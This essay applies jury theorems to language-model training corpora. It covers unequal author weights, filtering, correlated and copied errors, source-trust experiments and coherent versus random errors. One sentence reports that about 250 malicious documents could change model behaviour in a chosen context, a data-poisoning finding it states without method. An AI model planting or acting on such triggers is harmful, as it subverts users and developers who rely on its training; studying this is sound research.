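- A multiple-choice question gives each answer its own letter, so the wordings no longer compete. Separate yes-or-no questions do this too, but a model might say "yes" to two countries, much as a group's majority verdicts can contradict each other.

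Post-training can help if it teaches the model to use one standard wording, but the people or programs checking the answers must also recognise the other wordings. This is why Yang and colleagues gained little when they rewarded only exact matches.

### Which failure is more serious

The lack of judgments is a more serious problem for the jury argument than the number of possible answers. List and Goodin's theorem removes the need for a binary question, and grouping answers by meaning can combine votes split across different wordings. But neither can supply a vote when the author was telling a story or thought the answer too obvious to mention. We could label each passage with its author's view, but Penman's experiments suggest that ordinary training would often make poor use of the labels.

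This failure is more serious for some questions than for others. Encyclopedias, schoolbooks and quiz sites say directly and sincerely what Australia's capital is, so a corpus contains many judgments on that question, even if some people contributed far more than others. It probably contains fewer direct answers to whether most people have a spleen, although almost any adult could give one. Developers can collect the missing answers by asking people, as Kamath and colleagues did with their captions. A vote among those answers could meet the theorem's requirement of a definite question, but the voters would be the survey participants, not the people who wrote the corpus.

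## Whether unequal weight for authors matters

Even on a question that many people answer sincerely, such as what Australia's capital is, some authors answer far more often than others. In the earlier example, 70 people posted the true answer once each and 30 posted the false answer ten times each, so the false answer had most of the posts. But that example assumed that only people who were wrong repeated themselves. If repeating an answer has nothing to do with being right, unequal weights are much less likely to give the false answer most of the posts.

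### What inequality alone costs

Suppose instead that each of the 100 people is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. As before, 30 of them post their answer ten times and the rest post once. The expected share of right posts is still 0.6, but the actual share varies more than if everyone posted once, because one prolific person's mistake adds ten wrong posts.

The effective number of voters measures this loss. It is the number of equal, independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the actual group. If the weights are *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

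(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)² / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

With equal weights this is *n*. In the example it is 370²/(70 × 1² + 30 × 10²) = 136,900/3,070, or about 45. The standard deviation of the share of right posts rises from 0.049 to 0.073, and the chance that the right answer wins falls from about 0.98 to about 0.91.

So this crowd of 100 is about as reliable as 45 equal voters, still far more reliable than one person. A larger crowd can make up for the loss. If 700 people post once and 300 post ten times, the crowd of 1,000 is about as reliable as 446 equal voters, and the right answer wins almost every time.

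Adding authors helps much less if a few of them keep nearly all the weight. If ten equally prolific authors wrote almost everything on a subject, the effective number of authors would stay close to ten no matter how many others posted once, and at *p* = 0.6 the right answer would win only about three quarters of the time. A similar problem arises in liquid democracy, where people can pass their votes to someone they consider more capable. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, cites a proof by Kahng and colleagues that liquid democracy cannot be guaranteed to do better than direct voting when people delegate only within their social circles, because a few delegates may collect a huge number of votes.

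### When prolific authors are wrong more often

Unequal weights are more dangerous when the people with more weight are also more likely to be wrong. The table keeps the same 100 people and numbers of posts but varies how competent the two groups are. The last two columns give the approximate chance that the right answer wins, first with one vote per person and then with one vote per post.

| Competence of the 30 who post ten times | Competence of the 70 who post once | Average by person | Average by post | Right answer wins, one vote per person | Right answer wins, one vote per post |
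|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 99% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 42% | 98% |

In the second row, the average person is right 61 percent of the time, and a vote among people would almost always pick the right answer. But the average post is right only 46 percent of the time, so a vote among posts usually goes wrong. It goes wrong more often as the crowd grows, and with ten times as many people of each kind, the right answer would win only about 3 percent of the time.

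The third row shows the opposite case, in which most people are wrong more often than right, but those who know the subject write much more about it. Equal weights would do worse than a coin toss here, while unequal weights nearly always give the right answer.

The difference between the two averages depends on the covariance of weight and competence, which is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises:

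average by weight = average by person + covariance of weight and competence / average weight

In the second row, the covariance of −0.567, divided by the average weight of 3.7, lowers the average from 0.61 to 0.46. Abreu and colleagues proved a condition for skill selection that similarly requires the more competent author to have more weight on each question.

A jury theorem for unequal votes therefore needs different premises from Condorcet's. If the voters are independent, the weighted majority converges on the right answer when the effective number of voters grows without limit and their weighted average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin. A large corpus may well satisfy the condition on the number of voters for popular subjects. Checking the competence condition requires evidence about who writes most, and this can't be inferred from the size of the corpus.

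### The best weights

For voters of unequal competence, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state a theorem that they credit to Shapley's earlier work and to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. If votes are independent and the two answers are equally likely at the outset, the rule most likely to pick the right one gives each voter a weight proportional to

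log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

As with equal votes, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 at *p* = 0.9 but only 1.5 at *p* = 0.6. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum of weights. Since log 9 is about 5.4 times log 1.5, a voter at 0.9 should have about 5.4 times the weight of a voter at 0.6, so it takes six voters at 0.6 to outweigh one at 0.9.

Shapley and Grofman illustrate the gain with a group of five whose competences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. The best weighted vote is right 92.7 percent of the time. It follows the two experts when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

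The weights don't have to be exact. Each expert in this group could have 26 percent of the vote or 47 percent, with the rest split equally among the others, and every decision would be the same. Small differences in competence can still change the best rule. With competences of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, a group does best to follow its third member. If the first member improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule and is right about 72 percent of the time.

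A corpus with very unequal author weights could therefore still combine answers well if the weights followed competence, but because of the logarithm, prolific authors would have to be extremely accurate to merit their weight. If ordinary authors are right 60 percent of the time, an author merits ten times their weight only by being right about 98 percent of the time. One person can easily write a hundred times as much as another, but only someone practically infallible would merit a hundred times the weight.

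The formula also gives a weight of zero to a voter who only guesses, and a negative weight to one who is wrong more often than right. If someone is right 40 percent of the time, the best rule treats their "yes" as weak evidence for "no". Author weights in next-token training are shares of text, so they cannot be negative. A model can still learn that some kind of source is usually wrong, but only from patterns in the corpus.

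### Who writes the text

Online writing is very unequal. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of that group's tweets. If everyone in the active quarter wrote the same amount, and everyone in the other three quarters wrote the same smaller amount, 100 such users would have an effective number of about 27. The true figure is lower because some people in the active quarter write far more than others.

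On a platform with millions of users, even a small fraction is a large crowd, so these figures alone do not refute the jury argument. Unequal weight is a greater danger on narrow subjects. For example, most of the text about a rare disease may come from a few specialists or from a few people selling a cure.

Websites show the same contrast. In 2023 the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI analysed C4, a widely used collection of web text, and found text from about 15 million sites. The largest was Google's collection of patents, with about half a percent of the tokens, and Wikipedia came second with about a fifth of a percent. No site comes close to dominating the collection, but a few may dominate the text on a particular question, especially one about patents.

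Language also affects how much weight an author gets. By OpenAI's count, 93 percent of the words in GPT-3's corpus were English. This matters most when people who speak different languages tend to hold different views. A question in Polish gives authors who write in Polish more weight than the same question in English, but a model trained on so little Polish text may have to rely on what it learned from English.

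A small number of documents can affect a model's behavior even when the corpus is huge. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could change how models of very different sizes behaved in a chosen context.

### How developers change the weights

Developers rarely train on raw web text. They remove duplicates, filter out text they consider poor, and repeat sources they consider good. Each step changes how much weight each author gets.

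The recipe OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020 shows how much a text's weight can depend on its source. Wikipedia made up 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available. Training used the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average, but used less than half of the text from filtered web pages. A passage in Wikipedia therefore had nearly eight times the weight of a similar passage on an ordinary web page.

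Under the optimal weights, an encyclopedia should get eight times the weight of ordinary web pages if it is right about 96 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and they are right 60 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure may be reasonable for the capitals of countries and too generous for other subjects. OpenAI chose the proportions by its view of each source's overall quality, so the extra weight was the same for every subject.

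Filtering gives some authors a weight of zero. The company Hugging Face tested filtering on FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus it published in 2024. It used a language model to rate sample pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept only the pages with high predicted scores, about 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on the selected text scored 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 33 percent for models trained on the same amount of unselected text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57 percent compared with 46 percent.

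Removing most of the authors made the models more accurate on these tests. We would not expect this from the jury argument, in which a larger number of authors is a reason for trust. But the result fits the theorem on optimal weights if the classifier favoured authors who knew more. The selected pages may also have helped because they had clearer explanations or resembled the tests, so the gain does not measure the authors' competence.

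Removing duplicates makes authors' weights more equal, because a text that appears on a thousand sites then counts once, but Hugging Face found that it can make a corpus worse. When its researchers removed near-duplicates across all their snapshots of the web together, they deleted about 90 percent of one of the oldest snapshots. A model trained on the deleted text did better than one trained on the text they kept, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. People apparently copy good pages more often than bad ones, or at least keep them online for longer, so removing copies made the weights less closely related to quality.

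All these methods rely on indirect signs of competence, which can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in debates about whether the most competent citizens should govern. Excluding voters without a university education, for example, might lower a group's competence, because those voters may know as much as the others or more. A filter for educational style may likewise remove a mechanic's blunt but correct advice about engines and keep a polished article that is wrong.

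### Whether models learn which sources to trust

Training might correct for poor weighting of authors. If models favour reliable kinds of source, as Evans suggested, competent authors could have more weight even when they wrote less.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models give more weight to some kinds of text when trained on equal amounts of each. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. They took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on all the biographies. They then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts.

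The table shows how often the model gave a higher probability to the version in the first style of each pair. If style made no difference, the figure would be about 50 percent.

| Styles compared | First style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

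The model thus slightly favoured formal and well-spelled text. It still preferred the newspaper version 64.8 percent of the time when Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel. Other models had similar preferences, and larger Pythia models favoured newspapers over social media more strongly than smaller ones did.

Li and colleagues then investigated where such preferences come from. They attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added biographies with no source, which agreed with the first group nine times as often as with the second. The model came to prefer the first group's version even for people without these extra biographies. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, it had no preference. The model could learn to prefer one group even when the sources differed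 only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

They could also reverse the model's preference for newspapers over novels by making the novels agree with most of the other text. The model had therefore learned which features went with agreement, not simply that formal writing deserves trust. In ordinary text, formality is probably one of those features.

This comes close to the theorem on optimal weights, except that the theorem gives weight to people who are usually right, while the model gave weight to sources that usually agreed with the rest of its training text. When most of that text is right, agreement is a good sign of competence, and the model's preference helps it on questions that only a few authors have written about. But when most of the text on a subject is wrong, a careful dissenter looks unreliable, and the preference strengthens the error. The preference also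 doesn't undo the effect of prolific authors, because the model learned from the number of supporting biographies, not the number of people who wrote them.

The experiment used invented people and a short period of extra training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the explanation by training a model from scratch, and that the results may not apply to real data. But there is a reason to expect models to rely on style. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models usually train on documents without any record of where they came from, so style is their main clue to the source. Some researchers have included web addresses in the training text, but only with small models.

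Other experiments name a source in the prompt to test whether a model has learned to use what it knows about sources. They do not measure how much weight a source had in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a news site gave a different figure, and asked again. They used 132 real sites with known reliability ratings, and figures ranging from a third of the true value to three times it.

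A model that used reliability well would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The models did little better than chance at this. They responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing good sources from bad. Several simple instructions helped, including telling a model to rate the source's reliability before answering, which suggests that models contain more information about sources than they normally use.

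Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a clearer preference with invented sources of different types. When two passages in a prompt contradicted each other, 13 open models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. If something similar happens in training, an author could make up for a lack of credibility by posting more.

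Even when a prompt states how reliable a source is, models differ widely in how much they respond to that information. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), prompts included a source's answer to a multiple-choice question, which was always wrong, and a note on how often the source was supposedly right. When the stated reliability rose from 20 to 90 percent, the rate at which a Gemma model followed the wrong answer rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent. For GPT-5.4 it rose only from 7.4 to 9.6 percent, and for Qwen3-32B it stayed at about 26 or 27 percent. Gemma's strong response may have been reasonable, since a source that is right 90 percent of the time deserves a lot of weight. No sensible weighting would produce Qwen's result, because it followed sources about equally often whether the prompt described them as usually right or usually wrong.

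A source can also be reliable on one subject and not on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) examines whether models extend an informant's good record on natural explanations to spiritual ones, and notes that a single rating for each source misses such differences. The optimal weight depends on the source's competence on the question being asked, so a general preference for newspapers or formal prose can only approximate it.

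### Whether silence helps

Giving no weight to people who write nothing could be an advantage, since a voter who only guesses should have no weight anyway. If people who don't know an answer tend to keep quiet, those who write will be more competent than the population as a whole.

In Karge's jury theorem, each agent has a fixed competence but doesn't know what it is. The agents first answer a series of practice questions, privately learning after each one whether they were right, and use the results to estimate the probability that their competence is above one half. On the final question, an agent votes only if this probability exceeds a set threshold. Karge proves that the majority of those who vote converges on the right answer if the agents' answers are independent, the average competence of all agents, including those who abstain, is above one half by a fixed margin, and the threshold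 is not so strict that competent agents almost never vote.

In Karge's simulations, half of the agents are right 75 percent of the time and the other half 35 percent. If agents vote only when they answer more than half of 19 practice questions correctly, about 99 percent of the better agents vote, but only about 9 percent of the worse ones. For a group of 50, this raises the chance of a correct majority from about 73 percent, when everyone votes, to about 99 percent, with ties counted as failures. If the threshold is very high, even good agents seldom reach it, and the group becomes less reliable.

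Karge also simulated groups in which the better agents began with too little confidence and the worse ones with too much. Abstention still helped, because the agents used the results of practice questions to correct their confidence. Without those results, the better agents would have abstained and the worse ones would have voted. If only the 25 worse agents in a group of 50 voted, the majority would be right about 6 percent of the time.

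Some authors get feedback of this kind. A programmer who posts a solution has often run the code to see whether it works, and other users may point out a mistake within minutes. People who write about the causes of a war or the effects of a diet may never find out that they were wrong, so they have less reason to stop. Silence therefore probably improves the evidence in a corpus more on programming than on diets. Many people also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to doubt: they are busy, they don't use the internet much, or they think the answer is too obvious to mention. Even on programming, Karge's theorem counts one vote for each agent who speaks, while a confident author can add as many votes to a corpus as they care to write.

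## Whether authors' errors are independent

Even if every author wrote exactly one passage, a thousand passages might not contain a thousand separate judgments, because authors who don't know each other can repeat an error from the same source. In March 2009, a student in Dublin added an invented quotation to Wikipedia's article on the composer Maurice Jarre, who had just died, and several newspapers copied it into their obituaries.

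In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe several kinds of common cause. Some are evidence, such as a witness report that every juror hears. Others shape how people think, such as a shared language or method. A few, such as a hot courtroom, have nothing to do with the question. Writers on a subject may likewise share a textbook, a news agency's report or an outdated definition.

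Common causes usually make authors' errors positively correlated. If one reader of a textbook answers a question correctly, the textbook is more likely to be right about it, so its other readers are more likely to be right too. The truth can have a similar effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that guilt may be easier to recognise than innocence, or the reverse. If guilt is easier to recognise, one juror's correct verdict makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, so the other jurors are more likely to be right.

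### Copied and machine-written text

Much of the news comes from a few sources. In a study published in 2008, researchers at Cardiff University traced the origins of about 2,200 stories in five British newspapers and found that about 60 percent relied wholly or mainly on news agencies or public relations material. The same claim in four newspapers may therefore reflect the judgment of one agency reporter.

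*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 14 percent of the articles in RealNews, a collection of news stories, had a near-duplicate in the collection, compared with 3 percent of the web pages in C4. Many of the duplicated news stories were the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting. Searches for near-duplicates miss articles in which a journalist rewrites an agency's report and keeps its error.

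Chatbots are a newer common cause of authors' errors. In 2025 the marketing company Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of the web, and it classed about half of those published since late 2024 as mostly machine-written. That year Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings, examined 900,000 web pages published in April. Its detector found some machine-written text on 74 percent of them but classed only 2.5 percent as entirely machine-written.

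These figures are rough, since detectors make mistakes and the two companies counted different things. They also describe new pages, whereas a training corpus includes many older ones, and developers filter out much of the text they consider poor. But if thousands of new pages draw on the same few chatbots, one chatbot's mistake can appear under thousands of authors' names.

### How much correlation costs

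Suppose *n* people each have competence *p*, and let *r* be the average correlation between pairs of them. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Each vote has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has an average covariance of *r* times that. To get the variance of the share of right votes, we add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, and divide by *n*²:

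variance of the share = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

For *m* independent voters the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. The correlated crowd's effective number of voters is therefore

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Actual number of voters | Effective number at *r* = 0.01 | Effective number at *r* = 0.05 | Effective number at *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 9.2 |
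| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

If voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones, and so do a million. The effective number of voters can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Unequal weights also reduce the effective number, but a larger crowd can often make up for that.

We can use the formula to estimate how much a dominant source reduces the effective number of passages. Suppose a fraction *s* of the passages on a question repeat one source's answer, and the other authors judge independently and are as competent as the source. Two passages picked at random both come from the source with probability *s*², so in a large corpus *r* is close to *s*² and the effective number is at most 1/*s*². If one chatbot had supplied a tenth of the passages, they would all together count as at most a hundred independent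 ones, and if it had supplied half, as at most four. In practice, chatbot text comes from several companies' models and people edit it, which should lower the correlation, though different models also tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### Following a leader

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but how often the majority is right also depends on the pattern of the correlation. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, include one model with an opinion leader who is exactly as competent as the followers. Each follower copies the leader's vote with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently.

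Suppose competence is 0.6 and followers copy the leader 10 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, a follower is still right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so a large enough crowd will outvote the leader. If followers copy 20 percent of the time, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a large crowd goes wrong whenever the leader does. When the leader is right, copying only helps, so with 20 percent copying a very large crowd is right exactly when the leader is, which is 60 percent of the time.

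The change comes at a copying probability of one sixth, where (1 − copying probability) × 0.6 = 0.5. For any competence *p* above one half, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*p*). This threshold is 44 percent when voters are right 90 percent of the time but only 2 percent when they are right 51 percent of the time, so the crowds that need the theorem most can tolerate almost no copying.

Above the threshold, adding followers can make the majority less accurate. With copying at 20 percent, a crowd of 101 followers is right about 74 percent of the time and a crowd of 1,001 about 64 percent, because when the leader is wrong, the smaller crowd is more likely to reach a correct majority by chance. The correlation between any two followers is only 0.2² = 0.04, so by the formula the crowd should count as up to 25 independent voters. But 25 independent voters would be right about 85 percent of the time, so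 the effective number greatly overstates the crowd's accuracy in this case.

Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extend the model to voters of unequal competence and to questions with more than two answers. They prove that below the threshold, the crowd converges on the right answer however incompetent the leader is, though it may have to be much larger. For two answers and an average competence of 0.6, their simplest bound guarantees a 98 percent chance of success with 196 independent voters, or with about 1,220 who copy a leader 10 percent of the time. Both figures are upper limits on the number needed, and 101 independent voters are enough.

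Copied text has much the same effect. If copies of one false story make up more than a sixth of the passages on a yes-or-no question, and the remaining authors are right 60 percent of the time, most of the passages will probably give the false answer.

A leader can also be better informed than the followers. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) cites David Estlund's finding that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable under some conditions. If a good encyclopedia is right 98 percent of the time on some subject, a crowd that follows it closely will be right about as often, which may be far more often than its members would be alone. But the thousandth page that repeats the encyclopedia's claim doesn't make the claim more credible. Pivato also cites a proof by Dietrich and List that a crowd relying on a small set of sources can't be more reliable than those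 sources, however large the crowd grows.

### Holding the common causes fixed

One reply is that correlated votes may still be independent conditional on their common cause. Suppose two people's only connection is that they read the same textbook. Their errors are correlated, but if we already know whether the textbook is right, learning that one reader answered correctly gives us no more evidence about whether the other did.

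The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a jury theorem with two assumptions. Whether each voter is correct is independent of whether the others are, once certain facts are held fixed, and every voter's probability of being correct is above one half whatever those facts are. The majority's reliability then rises with the size of the group and converges to 1, as in Condorcet's theorem.

Two made-up juries show how much the second assumption matters. The first is the jury from the earlier example of shared evidence, whose members are right with probability 0.7 in 90 percent of cases and 0.3 in the rest. Members of the second are right with probability 0.78 in half their cases and 0.54 in the other half. Both juries have an average competence of 0.66 and an average correlation of about 0.064, so the formula gives them the same effective number at every size. Yet if both juries are very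 large, the first is right in only 90 percent of cases and the second in practically all of them, because its members are more likely to be right than wrong even in their harder cases.

Whether real crowds resemble the second jury depends on what we hold fixed. In 2008 Dietrich identified a tension here, which Dietrich and Spiekermann summarise for groups whose members are about equally competent:

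| What we hold fixed | Are errors independent? | Is competence always above one half? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| Only which answer is correct | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer and all the common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

The last row is the situation of the jurors in the earlier example, whose security footage pointed to an innocent defendant.

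Dietrich and Spiekermann's way out is to ask for less. Their competence-sensitive theorem keeps independence given the common causes, but lets voters be worse than chance in some circumstances. It requires only that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3, and 0.55 at least as common as 0.45. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability approaches this limit:

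probability that the shared facts favour the truth + half the probability that they are neutral

If the evidence favours the truth in 80 percent of cases, misleads in 8 percent and points neither way in 12 percent, the limit is 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86.

The opinion-leader model shows why the condition on competence is necessary. When followers copy the leader 20 percent of the time, their competence is only 0.48 whenever the leader is wrong, which happens 40 percent of the time. This violates the condition, and the crowd becomes less accurate as it grows.

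For a corpus, the theorem's limit depends on the quality of what the authors had read, not on the number of authors. Nearly every source on Australia's capital is right, so the limit on that question is close to 1. If a profession relied on one flawed study, the limit on the questions that study covered would be much lower, and more articles from the profession would not raise it. Even perfect judges could be wrong if the evidence they shared was too thin to settle a question.

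A crowd might escape this limit if each member gathered new evidence. The encyclopedia's example is a group of doctors who each test the same patient for a virus, but something unusual about the patient's body could distort every test result. Some writing comes close to this, such as thousands of reports from people whose own phones crashed after an update. Each person is describing what they saw, so their agreement is much better evidence than the same number of articles about a news agency's report.

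### When correlation fades as the crowd grows

Pivato proves that a crowd can contain a great deal of copying and still converge on the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, his theorem requires that each voter be more likely to be right than a coin toss, by a fixed margin, and that the average covariance between voters' errors shrink towards zero as the crowd grows. The variance of the vote share then also goes to zero, and the share settles on the correct side of one half. This result closely resembles an earlier one by Krishna Ladha. Pivato's theorem also covers other voting methods, including the plurality rule and averages of numerical estimates.

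Suppose a crowd consists of families of ten, and everyone in a family votes the same way. In a crowd of a thousand, each person's vote is perfectly correlated with nine others and independent of the other 990, so the average correlation between two votes is 9/999, or about 0.009. In a crowd of a million, it is about 0.000009. The effective number of voters is always a tenth of the actual number, so it grows without limit as the crowd grows.

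Pivato applies the theorem to social networks in which only directly connected people have correlated errors. The crowd converges on the right answer if the average number of connections per person grows more slowly than the population. Some people can have enormous numbers of contacts, as in many real networks, as long as the average grows slowly enough. The guarantee doesn't apply if any two people have the same chance of being connected however large the population gets, because the average then grows in proportion to the population. Discussion also does no harm in the long run, provided no individual has too much influence on it.

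Pivato also observes that negative correlation between people's errors helps, because if one person tends to be right where another is wrong, their errors cancel more reliably than independent errors would. He sees this as a reason for a free press and for trials in which two sides argue opposite cases.

The theorem does not require authors to be isolated from each other. A corpus made up of small circles of people, each with its own sources and mistakes, could meet its conditions. Sources that reach everyone cause the difficulty. If a fifth of all authors take their answer from Wikipedia, the average correlation stays at about 0.04 whether there are a thousand authors or a million. Wikipedia, the large news agencies and the popular chatbots all seem to be sources of this kind. On subjects they cover, there is little reason to expect the average covariance to vanish.

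### Scattered errors and shared errors

These theorems are about voters, and a language model might treat shared errors differently than an election does. To test this, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on the mathematics problems described earlier, with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers (*Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, and later versions of the preprint). The random errors were plausible slips, such as a wrong sign at one step. A coherent error might be writing *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c* in every problem of that type, as if all the authors had learned from one bad textbook.

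Krestnikov expected models to favour the truth over random errors, because one correct rule describes the solutions more briefly than a long list of unrelated slips. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so models should favour neither. An early version of the preprint seemed to confirm this strongly. A model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one in 83.1 percent of pairs with random errors, but in only about half of pairs with coherent errors.

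The pairwise score exaggerated the effect. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the corpus are correct, and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong solutions. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one 5 percent. The correct solution then wins every comparison by ten to one, although the model does nothing to favor truth. When the error is coherent, the single wrong solution gets the full 50 percent and ties with the correct one.

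Krestnikov therefore used the measure described earlier, which compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones combined. For the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4 percent of the pairwise comparisons but held only 59.0 percent of the total probability. The table gives the correct solution's share for corpora in which each problem appears with both a right and a wrong solution, and for corpora in which it appears with only one of them.

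| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions | Random errors, one solution | Coherent errors, one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The low figures in the first column don't mean that small models preferred errors, because these models also assign probability to wrong solutions that appear nowhere in their corpus. When the errors were coherent and the corpus contained both solutions, the correct one received 43.5 to 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov found no preference for the truth at any model size.

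Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version. One was that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system becomes more complicated. The pairwise score had risen from 46.6 to 88.3 percent as the number of false rules increased from one to ten, but the correct solution's share of the probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. Another was that coherent errors push models below chance, a result caused by the solutions' length. The third was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

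The main contrast held in models of a newer design with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters. On problems they had not trained on, the correct solution received 55 to 57 percent against random errors and 49 to 51 percent against coherent ones. An older design with 413 million parameters reached only 51.2 percent against random errors, so the advantage may depend partly on the model's design.

There are two exceptions to the simple pattern. In a separate set of experiments, Krestnikov built a single false rule in a different way, and the correct solution's share against it was 56 to 63 percent at every size. A consistent error can therefore sometimes lose, but it is unclear which features of the rule decide this. In the other exception, the wrong answer varied between problems, but a model could predict it from a single digit in the problem, and the correct solution's share fell to between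 43 and 45 percent. The fall might reflect a pull towards predictable errors or just less confidence in the right answer, and the saved results are not enough to tell which. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong answer that the corpus would have used.

Nearly all the evidence in this single-author preprint comes from small models and artificial mathematics. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs, and text with names swapped consistently did about as well as the original. That agrees with the results for coherent errors, but the test with random swaps can't be interpreted because there were too many possible false paragraphs to count.

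The preference for truth over random errors is modest, but random errors also divide their probability among themselves, as the jury theorem for several answers would lead us to expect. When models wrote out their most probable solutions, those with 86 million parameters solved 52.8 percent of problems after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on coherent ones. Even when each problem came with four different random errors and one correct solution, a model of this size ranked the correct solution above a given error in 76.3 percent of comparisons. When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions three to two, the smallest model ranked the false solution higher 72 percent of the time.

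## Whether the commonest answer is usually right

A false answer wins whenever it outnumbers the true one, as Krestnikov's coherent errors did in his smallest model. How far we can trust the most common answer in a real corpus depends on how often this happens. The frequency varies by question, since the same crowd can have a competence of 0.99 on one question and 0.2 on another.

Nearly everyone who writes about an everyday fact, such as the capital of Australia, gets it right, so the most common answer is reliable even if the authors copied each other or some wrote far more than others. But a crowd adds little on these questions, because one author picked at random would almost always be right too.

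When most people share a misconception, the majority answer is usually wrong. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is well known, but the capital is Harrisburg. If 80 percent of people make this mistake, the majority vote of three people chosen at random is right about 10 percent of the time, and the majority vote of 101 is almost never right.

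Whether the most common answer to a specialist question is right depends largely on who writes about it. Most people don't know the correct dose of a rarely used drug, but most of them never write about it, and the pharmacists who do are usually right. The most common answer is less reliable for back pain and dieting, because people with no training often write about them.

The most common answer can be wrong when a finding was revised recently, even if every author was careful. Doctors once advised parents to keep peanuts away from young children at risk of allergies, until a large trial published in 2015 found that eating peanuts from infancy prevented most peanut allergies in such children. Articles with the old advice still exist. If a finding stands for twenty years before a better study overturns it, and people write about the subject equally often every year, the old answer stays more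 common for another twenty years. Asking a model for current advice may steer it towards newer text, but only if its training corpus contains some.

### Questions that invite a common mistake

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested models on common misconceptions by writing 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The questions covered subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. The best model, from a group that included GPT-2 and GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

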